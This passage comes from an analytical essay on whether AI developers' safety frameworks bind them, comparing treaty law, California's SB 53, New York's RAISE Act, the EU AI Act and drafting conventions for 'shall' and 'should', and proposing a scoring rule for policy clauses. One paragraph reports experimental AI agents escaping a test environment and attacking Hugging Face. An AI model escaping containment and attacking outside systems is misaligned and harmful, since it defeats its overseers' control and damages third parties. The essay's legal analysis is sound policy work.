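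The weak point of the judgment was its finding that France intended to be bound. Judge de Castro, dissenting, saw no sign that France had wanted to take on an obligation with the force of a treaty. A chamber of the Court was stricter in 1986. Mali's president had told a journalist that his government would respect a regional commission's ruling on a disputed border even if the line ran through his own capital. The chamber held that his statement did not bind Mali, partly because nothing had prevented the two countries from making an ordinary agreement.

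In 2006 the UN's International Law Commission summarised the law on unilateral declarations in ten Guiding Principles. A declaration can create obligations if an authority with the power to commit the state makes it publicly and shows the will to be bound. Its terms must be clear and specific, and if their scope is in doubt, they are read narrowly. Under the last principle, a state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms about revocation, how far others have relied on the declaration, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

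The Court had read France's promise as binding only within its exact terms. This restrictive reading had consequences in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests. New Zealand asked the Court to re-examine the matter, and the Court refused because its 1974 judgment had concerned atmospheric tests.

These rules do not apply to companies, but a scorer can use them by analogy to assess a promise that has no counterparty. The scorer asks who issued the promise, whether it was public, how specific it is, whether its author showed an intention to be bound, and how it can be withdrawn. A typical framework does well on publicity and authority, since the company publishes it under its own name, but intention is much harder to show. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison also provide for their own revision, which counts under the last principle. A state that had issued such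 a text could probably change it without acting arbitrarily.

### What can bind a company to its own policy

Companies take on legal obligations mainly through domestic law. In the United States, the most general source is the law against deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices. Since the late 1990s, it has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies that no statute required.

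State law can reach further. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court let a suit proceed over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated the statements as commercial speech even though they described labour practices rather than shoes. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. These laws are aimed more at false statements than at broken promises, so a company that sincerely announces a plan, changes its mind and openly says so has probably deceived nobody.

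California is now testing how far this approach extends to AI safety. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute but not SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on the breach of another statute.

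OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, so a win on that ground alone would provide little evidence about the legal force of a published policy. The FTC has also opened an industry-wide investigation, but such inquiries can take years (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

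Investors who sue over false statements under securities law must generally show that a material statement was false, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Courts tend to excuse broad expressions of values. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was violating it, reasoning that such a code is aspirational. Specific claims are riskier for a company. After an explosion killed 29 workers at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, a court let shareholders pursue a suit over the company's statements about its safety record.

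A contract usually requires an exchange between identifiable parties, which a policy posted on a website rarely creates. Even putting a code into a contract may not help the people it is meant to protect. Wal-Mart wrote labour standards into its agreements with foreign suppliers, and workers at those suppliers sued to enforce them. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had not promised to use it. But New Jersey's highest court ruled in 1985 that an employee handbook's promises about dismissal can bind an employer unless the handbook contains a clear and prominent disclaimer. An AI developer could give its customers an enforceable right by writing a safety promise into its contracts with them.

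### SB 53 and the developer's own text

A statute is binding without proof of intention, deception or exchange. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally requires a developer to follow its own framework. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the full text as enacted, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue, counting affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must write a framework, implement it, comply with it and publish it conspicuously on their websites.

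The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to serious incidents and the risks of using models inside the company. The law does not set the thresholds or safeguards, and it does not require developers to withhold dangerous models. A developer is bound by such a rule only if it puts one in its own framework.

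The legal duty covers protocols for "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A clause about a smaller harm, such as bad medical advice to one user, may therefore fall outside the duty even if it appears in the same document.

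A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. These rules resemble deception law, but the state does not have to show that a consumer was misled.

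A large developer that makes a forbidden statement, or fails to follow its framework, publish a required document or report a serious incident, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Act has no rule for counting violations. A single maximum penalty would be about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers. Amendments to the bill had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

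Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. SB 53 gives members of the public no right to sue for noncompliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A private plaintiff who has lost money might try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but courts would have to decide whether SB 53 allows that. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the Attorney General and can sue if the company retaliates.

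The law gives companies a reason to promise less. If every firm commitment is a possible violation and the law sets no minimum content, a cautious legal department will prefer "we will consider" to "we will". According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, California deliberately let companies design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise and the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. The report lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices the state still faces. In August 2026, OpenAI itself called for amendments to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

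A scorer must also check which document the statute covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue as a voluntary policy. The duty to comply may not apply to a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, although the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could still apply.

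### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the California model but takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it does not yet oblige anyone to comply with a framework. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. Large developers must publish a framework, implement it and review it at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

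Developers must report serious incidents to New York State within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services supervises the law, and a new unit under the state's Attorney General will lead that office's enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and adds independent audits.

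The EU AI Act imposes duties that the legislature wrote. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

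The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to give the Commission's AI Office access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. A signatory that ignores its own framework does not automatically break the Act, but it weakens its main evidence that it meets Article 55. Companies that don't sign the Code must show compliance another way.

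These arrangements pose opposite problems for a scorer. California attaches a firm duty to whatever the company wrote, even a trivial promise. The European duty to mitigate risk applies regardless of what the company wrote, but it is vague, and a promise in the framework is tied to it only indirectly.

### One sentence at several levels

A hypothetical California frontier model developer publishes this sentence: "We will not release a model that reaches our biological threshold until the safeguards for that threshold are in place." Every row below uses the same wording.

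| Where the sentence stands | What a breach can lead to | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary policy that disclaims legal effect | Criticism; a deception claim if the policy misled people | 1 |
| The same policy without the disclaimer, while revenue is below $500 million | The same | 2 |
| The framework required by SB 53, once revenue has passed $500 million | A suit by the Attorney General and penalties | 4 |
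| A contract that neither side can change alone | A suit by the customer | 6 |

The move from level 2 to level 4 can happen on 1 January without the company signing anything or changing its mind, because the Act uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. In the 2000 article, binding force depends on what the parties intended. Under SB 53 the legislature's intention counts instead, so a disclaimer in the framework could not cancel the statutory duty to comply with it. An indicator score for a corporate promise therefore needs to be reported with the date, the jurisdiction and the company's size.

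For a signatory to the EU Code, the company's sentence would stay at level 2, because the commitment to implement the framework is voluntary. The mitigation duty in Article 55 should have its own entry at level 6, with its vagueness recorded under precision. Scoring the company's sentence at 6 would credit the company with a duty it did not write.

### The power to amend

The SB 53 row stops at level 4 because the developer can change the sentence. The Act requires a review of the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. It can weaken the text without anyone's approval. The Act does not specify which version governs between the change and publication.

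The Limited Test Ban Treaty requires a party to give three months' notice before leaving, so other governments have time to respond. A developer covered by SB 53 can change its policy first and give notice afterward. Amending the policy also has a larger effect than using an ordinary escape clause, because an escape clause excuses one party while the rule continues for the others, whereas an amendment ends the rule for everyone.

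A developer can repeal or rewrite its framework by itself. This distinguishes frameworks from statutes and treaties, which are considered binding even though legislatures repeal laws and states leave treaties. The people a statute binds cannot repeal it by themselves, and a state that leaves a treaty cannot rewrite it.

Other areas of law limit how a company uses such a power. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), California's Supreme Court allowed a telephone company to withdraw a promise of job security to its managers because the policy had been in force for a reasonable time, the company gave reasonable notice, and the change did not take away benefits that employees had already earned. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal data, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it already held. Under both cases,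 a company can change its policy for the future, but people who relied on the old one are protected. Few people could claim that protection under a safety framework, since those at risk from a dangerous model have usually neither bought anything from the developer nor worked for it.

Scorers should treat the power to amend, like legal status, as a property of the whole document. If the developer can amend a binding framework alone, scorers should cap every clause at level 4. The same power should not lower a voluntary policy below level 2, because a text without legal force has no obligation for an amendment to remove. Scorers can also record who must approve a change, how much notice the company gives, and whether new wording applies to models it has already tested. These notes would distinguish a framework that needs a board vote and 90 days' public notice to change from one that a manager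 can edit overnight, though both would be capped at level 4.

The cap reflects how secure the promise is in future and does not excuse past conduct. If the hypothetical developer releases a model in May without the promised safeguards and deletes the sentence in June, the May release still broke the framework in force at the time, and the Attorney General could sue over it. A scorer should therefore keep every version of the text and score a company's conduct against the version in force when it acted.

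## Scoring obligation by modal verbs and drafting conventions

Legal status usually covers a whole document, so a scorer starts with modal verbs such as "shall", "should" and "may" to distinguish firm clauses from loose ones within it. Diplomats, engineers and standards bodies all have rules for these verbs, but the rules conflict. In a British memorandum, "will" signals that no legal duty exists, while in a company policy it is often the firmest verb.

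### Treaties and memoranda

In a treaty, "shall" marks a legal duty. Governments that want to record an understanding without taking on legal duties often write "will" instead. The British government describes its practice in *Treaties and MOUs* (2022), where MOU stands for memorandum of understanding. Hill, a treaty lawyer and consultant to the British foreign ministry, lists the substitutions that turn treaty language into non-binding language in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* (2024): "shall" becomes "will", "agree" becomes "decide" or "accept", "parties" becomes "participants", and "enter into force" becomes "come into operation". The *Guidance Note* from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) also pairs "shall" with "will".

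The *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation in the Field of Conflict Resolution*, which Britain and Qatar concluded in October 2025, follows this style. In it, the two governments are "Participants" that "express their understanding", whereas parties to a treaty would "agree".

Hill also lists "commitments" as the non-binding counterpart of the treaty word "obligations". The companies that promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks did so in a text called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A British treaty lawyer would take that title as a sign that nobody meant to be legally bound.

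The verb is evidence of legal status but isn't conclusive. Hill notes that some states also use the title "memorandum of understanding" for binding texts, and thinks it important to allow some variety. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* says that the language of non-binding documents varies considerably, and advises negotiators to confirm with the other side that the text creates no binding obligations.

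### "Shall" and "should" in Paris

In a binding treaty, the choice of verb can matter a great deal. On 12 December 2015, the last day of the Paris climate conference, delegates received a final draft of Article 4.4 under which developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. For developing countries, the same article used "should". American officials objected because a legal duty to adopt such targets could have forced President Obama to seek the consent of the Senate, which would almost certainly have refused. They maintained that "shall" was a mistake, since earlier drafts had used "should". A UN official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement shortly afterwards.

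The episode comes close to a controlled comparison, because the verb changed while the treaty, the countries addressed and the action stayed the same. The Americans were ready to join a treaty that recommended the targets, but not one that required them. Both versions were otherwise quite imprecise, since the sentence gives no figure or date.

In 2016 Lavanya Rajamani, a scholar of international environmental law, classified the provisions of the Paris Agreement as hard obligations, soft obligations and non-obligations. She considered each provision's verb, whether it appears in the preamble or the operative text, whom it addresses, what it requires, how precise it is, and whether any institution checks performance.

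Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement is a hard obligation because "each Party shall" prepare, communicate and maintain a national target, which binds every country separately. "Parties shall", without "each", can describe a joint duty, which makes it harder to tell which country has failed. Article 7.9 also uses "each Party shall", but it qualifies the duty to engage in adaptation planning with "as appropriate", which leaves more to the country's discretion. Article 4.4 is soft because it uses "should". In Article 8.1 the parties "recognize the importance" of averting loss and damage from climate change, which requires no conduct and so cannot be breached.

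Article 4.3 is harder to score. It says each country's next target "will represent a progression" beyond its current one. The negotiators used "shall" elsewhere in the article, so their choice of "will" looks deliberate, and Rajamani read it as a strong expectation rather than a duty.

### Verbs in technical standards

Engineers need to know exactly which parts of a specification they have to implement. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards and publishes them in a series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (RFC 2119; Bradner, 1997) defines the verbs for the whole series. MUST and SHALL both mark an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that an engineer may have valid reasons to ignore an item, but must first understand and weigh the full implications. MAY marks an item as optional.

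This definition of SHOULD is stricter than the everyday meaning. An engineer who ignores a SHOULD without considering the consequences has not followed the standard, even if the result is good. A scorer could apply the same test to a company that departs from one of its own recommendations, by looking for a record of its reasons.

Bradner also warned that the force of the words depends on the requirement level of the document they appear in. A MUST in an optional specification binds only those who choose to implement it. He wanted authors to use the strong verbs only where systems would otherwise fail to work together or could cause harm.

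His memo left open what a lower-case "must" meant, and used both "must" and "MUST" in the same paragraph. Twenty years later, Leiba (2017) settled in RFC 8174, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, that only words in capitals have the defined meanings. He added that a lot of text without any of the key words still sets requirements. A search for capitalized verbs would therefore miss some of the duties in an internet standard.

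The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set rules for drafting their industrial standards in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021). The rules reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations, "may" for permission, "can" for possibility or ability, and "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, such as laws of nature. They forbid using "may not" for prohibitions, since readers can take it to mean that the action is optional.

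| Verb | British treaty practice | IETF, in capitals | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shall | Legal duty | Absolute requirement | Requirement |
| Must | No special role | Absolute requirement | Outside constraint |
| Will | Intention without legal duty | Not defined | Not a form for requirements |
| Should | Recommendation | Follow unless there are good, considered reasons not to | Recommendation |
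| May | Permission | Truly optional | Permission |

*Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, the equivalent rule from the engineering association IEEE, allows "will" only in statements of fact. ISO also advises authors to give information in the present tense and instructions in the imperative, so "Switch on the recorder" is a requirement even though it contains no modal verb.

### Why company policies are harder to read

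Companies rarely define the verbs in their policies, so a scorer usually has to infer their meaning from ordinary English. A developer could avoid this by following the IETF's practice of stating near the beginning of a document which words mark a firm promise.

Scorers can ask what event would show that the author had broken the commitment. If a company writes "we will test every model before release", one untested release is a breach. If it writes "we aim to test every model", an untested release is not a breach as long as the company tried, and outsiders can seldom tell how hard it tried. "We expect to test every model" is a forecast, which can be wrong without breaking a promise. "We may test" leaves the company free to test or not.

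The present tense is the hardest to score. "We evaluate our models for dangerous capabilities" could describe what the company does this year or promise what it will do next year. If the company stops, readers who took the sentence as a promise will think it was broken, while the company can reply that the description is out of date. A trigger or an interval makes it more plausible to read the sentence as a promise. "Before each release, we evaluate the model" reads like a standing procedure, though the company could still say that it described past practice.

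A present-tense sentence can be weak as a promise and still carry legal risk. A company that writes "we evaluate every model" when it doesn't has misstated a fact, which may count as deception.

### The grading of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, graded in detail the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for a particular user. A football, for example, makes a game possible only for someone who finds it, can play and knows others who want to join in. Co-author Jenny Davis had earlier developed six grades for such effects: request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest because users cannot work around them.

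Coggins and colleagues applied the grades to three decision-makers at OpenAI: its leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates; the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that recommends safeguards; and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the risks in the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks in 24 categories.

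| Subject | Grade |
|---|---|
| Evaluating risks in 3 categories, including cyberattacks and weapons | Requests some evaluation |
| Studying risks in 3 categories, including AI that pursues its own goals | Requests some research |
| Evaluating risks in the other 18 categories | Allows |
| Leadership appointing the SAG and paying for evaluations | Requests |
| Leadership deciding without the SAG | Allows |
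| The SAG blocking a leadership decision | Refuses |
| Deploying models with "Medium" capabilities | Encourages |
| Oversight and intervention by the board | Requests |

Coggins and colleagues graded nothing in the framework as "demands" and concluded that it guarantees no risk mitigation. They also found that it encourages OpenAI to deploy systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones, especially if other developers do so.

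Coggins and colleagues attribute the missing "demands" partly to the framework being "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same argument would apply to statutes and treaties, which are also only documents that people can disobey. If a demand is something nobody can work around, no text can make one, so anyone could have predicted the result without reading OpenAI's policy. The grades are also inconsistent. Coggins and colleagues graded the sentence that denies the SAG a "filibuster" as refusing, which ranks equal to demanding, although it is in the same file.

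Their scheme allows a better argument, because its other half covers the conditions under which an object has its effect, including whether the people concerned treat it as legitimate. A policy can constrain a company if staff follow it and a board enforces it, but not if everyone ignores it. They acknowledged that they had not systematically studied how the framework interacts with regulation. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large developer that ignores its own policy may now face a penalty.

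The finding about "Medium" capabilities is also weaker than it looks. It rests on a sentence in which OpenAI explained that it was removing the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in operations. The 2023 version already let the company deploy models whose remaining risk it rated medium or lower. Dropping the label didn't change that permission, so "allows" fits better than "encourages". The 18 categories graded "allows" mostly got that grade because the framework has no clause about them, so a scorer of provisions should leave those entries blank. OpenAI also tests for some of these risks under other policies, as Coggins and colleagues note. When it released o3 and o4-mini, it reported evaluations of several risks, including bias and hallucinations.

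Their evidence about who decides is stronger. The framework is explicit that leadership may reject the SAG's recommendations or decide without the group. But it also lets the board reverse a decision, so the chief executive's power is unilateral only in relation to the SAG.

They doubted this check partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "currently co-leads" the board's safety committee. They cite OpenAI's May 2024 announcement that it had formed the committee with Altman as one of four leaders. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that it would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members. The claim was therefore out of date when the paper appeared a year later. Their other reason for doubt, the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023,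 does not depend on who sits on the committee.

Coggins and colleagues did not report whether two people grading separately would assign the same grades. "Requests" is hard to apply consistently because it covers a duty to pay for evaluations, a promise to avoid disruption and a power to overrule the chief executive. A rule that breaks each sentence into parts should be easier to apply the same way each time.

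### A coding rule for single provisions

The rule below scores the strength of wording from 0 to 3, separately from the six levels of legal status. The scorer begins with the verb, then checks the subject, the object and the condition. If a sentence contains two promises, each gets its own score.

| Part | What the scorer finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Shall", "must", "is required to", "only if", or "will" about conduct the subject controls | 3 |
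| Verb | "Should", "aim to" or "intend to"; present tense that assigns a role or has a trigger or interval | 2 |
| Verb | "May", "can", "could" or "expect to" | 1 |
| Verb | "Recognize" or "believe"; any other present tense | 0 |
| Subject | Nobody named, and more than one person or body could be responsible | Subtract 1 from a score of 2 or 3 |
| Object | Only an effort, such as trying or considering | At most 2 |
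| Condition | Any trigger or exception | No change; record it and who decides whether it applies |

If a document defines its own verbs, those definitions replace the verb rows. The limit on "will" excludes forecasts, such as "some models will reach this threshold".

The rule takes the verb's object into account because a strong verb can introduce a very small duty. When Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir judged which trade obligations were enforceable, they also had to look at what each clause required. A condition does not change the score because "if a model reaches the threshold, we will pause" is a firm promise about a limited set of cases, and deducting points would make it look like a vague promise about all cases.

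Six sentences from OpenAI's April 2025 framework show how the rule works. Three of them need two rows.

| Wording | Subject | Verb | Condition | Object | Score | Affordance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leadership "is responsible for Resourcing the implementation" of the framework | Leadership | Present, assigns a role | None | Resources, amount not given | 2 | Requests |
| 2a. Leadership "can approve or reject" the SAG's recommendations | Leadership | Can | None | Decision on safeguards | 1 | Allows |
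| 2b. The board's committee "provides oversight of these decisions" | Committee | Present, assigns a role | None | Oversight | 2 | Requests |
| 3. The SAG "will strive to recommend" actions that disrupt as little as possible | SAG | Will | None | Effort | 2 | Requests |
| 4a. The committee "will be given visibility into processes" | Not named | Will | None | Access to information | 2 | Requests |
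| 4b. The committee "can review decisions" | Committee | Can | None | Review | 1 | Requests |
| 5. "Where necessary, the Board may reverse a decision" | Board | May | Board finds it necessary | Reversal | 1 | Requests |
| 6a. OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards | OpenAI | Could | Another developer has a dangerous system | Different safeguards | 1 | Encourages |
| 6b. "But only if" it announces the change and stays more protective than that developer | OpenAI | Only if | OpenAI adjusts its safeguards | Announcement and stricter safeguards | 3 | No separate grade |

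Sentence 6 shows why splitting matters, because a scorer who gave it a single 1 would miss two firm limits on how OpenAI may relax its safeguards. ISO/IEC similarly list "only … is permitted" among the equivalents of "shall". The sentence also requires OpenAI to share information that supports its claim to be more protective, and to make its own assessment that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

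The board's power in sentence 5 and leadership's power in sentence 2a both score 1, but leadership's power loosens the framework by allowing leadership to set aside a safety recommendation, which the board can restore. A scorer should therefore note who holds each permission and never treat several scores of 1 as a measure of how free the company is.

These sentences all concern who decides, or when the safeguards may change, so they are weak evidence of how firm the framework is as a whole. Its rule against deploying a model at the "High" threshold before safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk would score 3 for wording. The vagueness of "sufficiently" should be scored under precision.

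Present-tense sentences make the total less certain. A cautious scorer can score each document twice, once with every such sentence at 0 and once with every one at 3. If two companies' order changes between the two scorings, their ranking depends on a guess about what the companies meant, and the scorer should report both results.

### Where the verb misleads

A text without legal force can still contain "shall". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was only aspirational when governments adopted it, says that "no one shall be held in slavery or servitude". The framework document of Wilton Park (2025), a British foreign ministry agency that hosts diplomatic conferences, states that it conveys no legal powers or responsibilities, but it also provides that if the agency sets up a subsidiary, "there shall be a document" setting out the arrangements between them.

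The Wilton Park sentence also does not say who has to write the document, so the agency, the ministry and the new subsidiary could each expect one of the others to do it. The coding rule therefore lowers the sentence's wording score from 3 to 2, and its legal status is level 1. The Universal Declaration's ban on slavery similarly does not say which governments or individuals must act to end the practice. Company policies also omit the responsible party in sentences such as "safeguards will be in place", which leave nobody answerable if the safeguards are missing.

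Verbs can also make a text look weaker than it is. In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France "will be in a position" to move to underground nuclear tests after that summer's series. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments, the International Court of Justice counted this announcement among the statements that together bound France, although on its own it reads as a forecast about French capabilities.

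## Clauses that let the author judge its own compliance

Under the coding rule for verbs, the scorer records who decides whether a condition applies, which is often the party that made the promise. "We will pause development if a model is too dangerous" has a firm verb, but the company that wrote it also tests the model, decides what "too dangerous" means and loses money if it pauses. Governments have put similar conditions in treaties for more than a century, and international courts have gradually worked out which parts an outsider can still review.

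### Auto-interpretation and self-judging clauses

The international lawyer Leo Gross examined the general problem in a 1953 essay. States have no higher authority to interpret the law for them, so each government interprets its own obligations and acts on that interpretation. Gross called this auto-interpretation and stressed that it produces only a claim, which does not settle the question or bind other states. But when nobody has the authority to correct the claim, it has much the same effect in practice as a decision. Abbott and colleagues saw the same weakness in vague norms, and added that the international system has no central legislature to overturn self-serving interpretations.

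*If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese, 2009) defined self-judging clauses as provisions that let a state escape or depart from an obligation on the basis of its own subjective assessment. Phrases such as "if the state considers" and "in the state's opinion" usually mark them. A 1986 convention between Djibouti and France on help with criminal investigations has one ground for refusal with this wording and another without it. Either state may refuse a request if it "considers" that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. It may also refuse if the offence is not a crime in both countries, which a judge can check by reading the two criminal codes.

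Auto-interpretation can occur under any wording, as long as no outsider can correct the author. Self-judging wording matters even when a court has full authority over the dispute, because the court must respect the discretion that the parties wrote into the clause. Schill and Briese distinguish this discretion from deference, which a court chooses to grant. For example, the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights in a public emergency to the extent "strictly required". That wording does not reserve the judgement for the state, but in *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978) the European Court of Human Rights left much of it to national authorities because they were closer to events. The Court can choose to review the next case more strictly, but it would have much less room to do so if the parties had written "which the state considers required".

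Self-judging wording does not always ruin a promise. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts must enforce foreign arbitration awards, but they may refuse if they find that enforcement would violate their own country's public policy, an exception critics called a loophole. Refusals have been rare because most national courts have read "public policy" narrowly. Those courts usually had nothing to gain from refusing, whereas a company that judges its own safety policy bears the burden of a strict reading.

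### "Necessary" and "which it considers necessary"

The leading case on the wording is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had mined Nicaraguan ports, attacked oil installations and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these acts violated a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. The treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests.

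The Court compared this clause with Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for the same purpose. The two governments had not used the GATT wording, although it already existed in 1956. The Court concluded that it could decide for itself whether a measure was necessary, and held that the mining and the attacks could not possibly have been necessary. On the embargo, it found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies had become a threat in May 1985, since Washington had been criticizing the same policies for four years.

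Investment tribunals took the same approach after Argentina's economic crisis of 2001 and 2002. Foreign investors brought claims over the government's emergency measures, and Argentina replied that its investment treaty with the United States let it judge what its security required. The treaty covered "measures necessary" for that purpose, without the word "considers". In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal held that when states want to reserve such a right, "they do so expressly". By then, the United States had started including "considers" in its investment treaties as standard.

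A scorer should therefore look for words that let the author judge its own compliance. A sensitive subject, such as national security or a company's trade secrets, does not make a clause self-judging.

### Good faith as the limit

For decades it was unclear whether a court could review a state's decision under a clause that left that decision to the state. When the United States accepted the International Court's jurisdiction in 1946, it excluded matters within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America". In 1955 Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner, killing several Americans, and the United States sued. Bulgaria relied on the American reservation, since either side in a case may use the other's reservations against it. The United States first argued that no state could make such a determination arbitrarily. In 1960 it accepted instead that no tribunal could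 review one, and dropped the case.

The International Court of Justice settled the question for a treaty clause in *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008). Bernard Borrel, a French magistrate working at Djibouti's justice ministry, died there in 1995. In November 2004 Djibouti asked France for its investigation file under the 1986 convention. The French investigating judge refused because the file contained declassified "defence secret" documents and information about another case. France argued that it alone could make that decision.

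The Court held that the clause gave France wide discretion, but that France had to use it in good faith and the Court could check whether it had. It asked whether the competent authority had made the decision, whether it had acted in good faith, and whether its reasons fell within the interests listed in the clause, and found that France had met all three tests. The investigating judge had not explained why France could not send part of the file with the sensitive pages removed, but the Court inferred from France's own pleadings that intelligence material ran through all of it. The Court had never seen the file, so its review was light. *Declaration of Judge Keith* agrees that the Court could examine the reasons but calls its power to do so "very limited".

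France lost instead on Article 17 of the convention, which required reasons for any refusal, because the French ambassador's letter to Djibouti gave none. France said it had cited the exception in an earlier letter but could not prove that it had sent that letter. The Court added that a bare citation would not have been enough, because a brief explanation also lets the refusing state show its good faith. It treated the duty to explain as separate from the exception, so France could still rely on the exception despite giving no reasons.

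### The security exception in trade law

Article XXI of GATT came before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel after Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory. Russia argued that invoking the article put its actions beyond review. The panel disagreed in April 2019, holding that "which it considers" applies to only some elements of the exception and setting a standard of review for each element (report quoted in IELP Blog, *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, 2019).

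| Element of the exception | Who decides | What the panel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The state acted in time of war or another emergency in international relations | Panel | Whether this is true, judged objectively |
| The state has an essential security interest at stake | State | Whether it names the interest in good faith and explains it sufficiently |
| The measure protects that interest | State | Whether the connection is at least plausible |
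| The measure is necessary | State | Nothing further |

The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more a state must explain. The panel also gave an example of bad faith: a government relabels ordinary trade interests as security interests to escape its commitments. Russia met the panel's test because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency, and the panel found the transit restrictions plausible as a response, although Russia had said little about the interests at stake.

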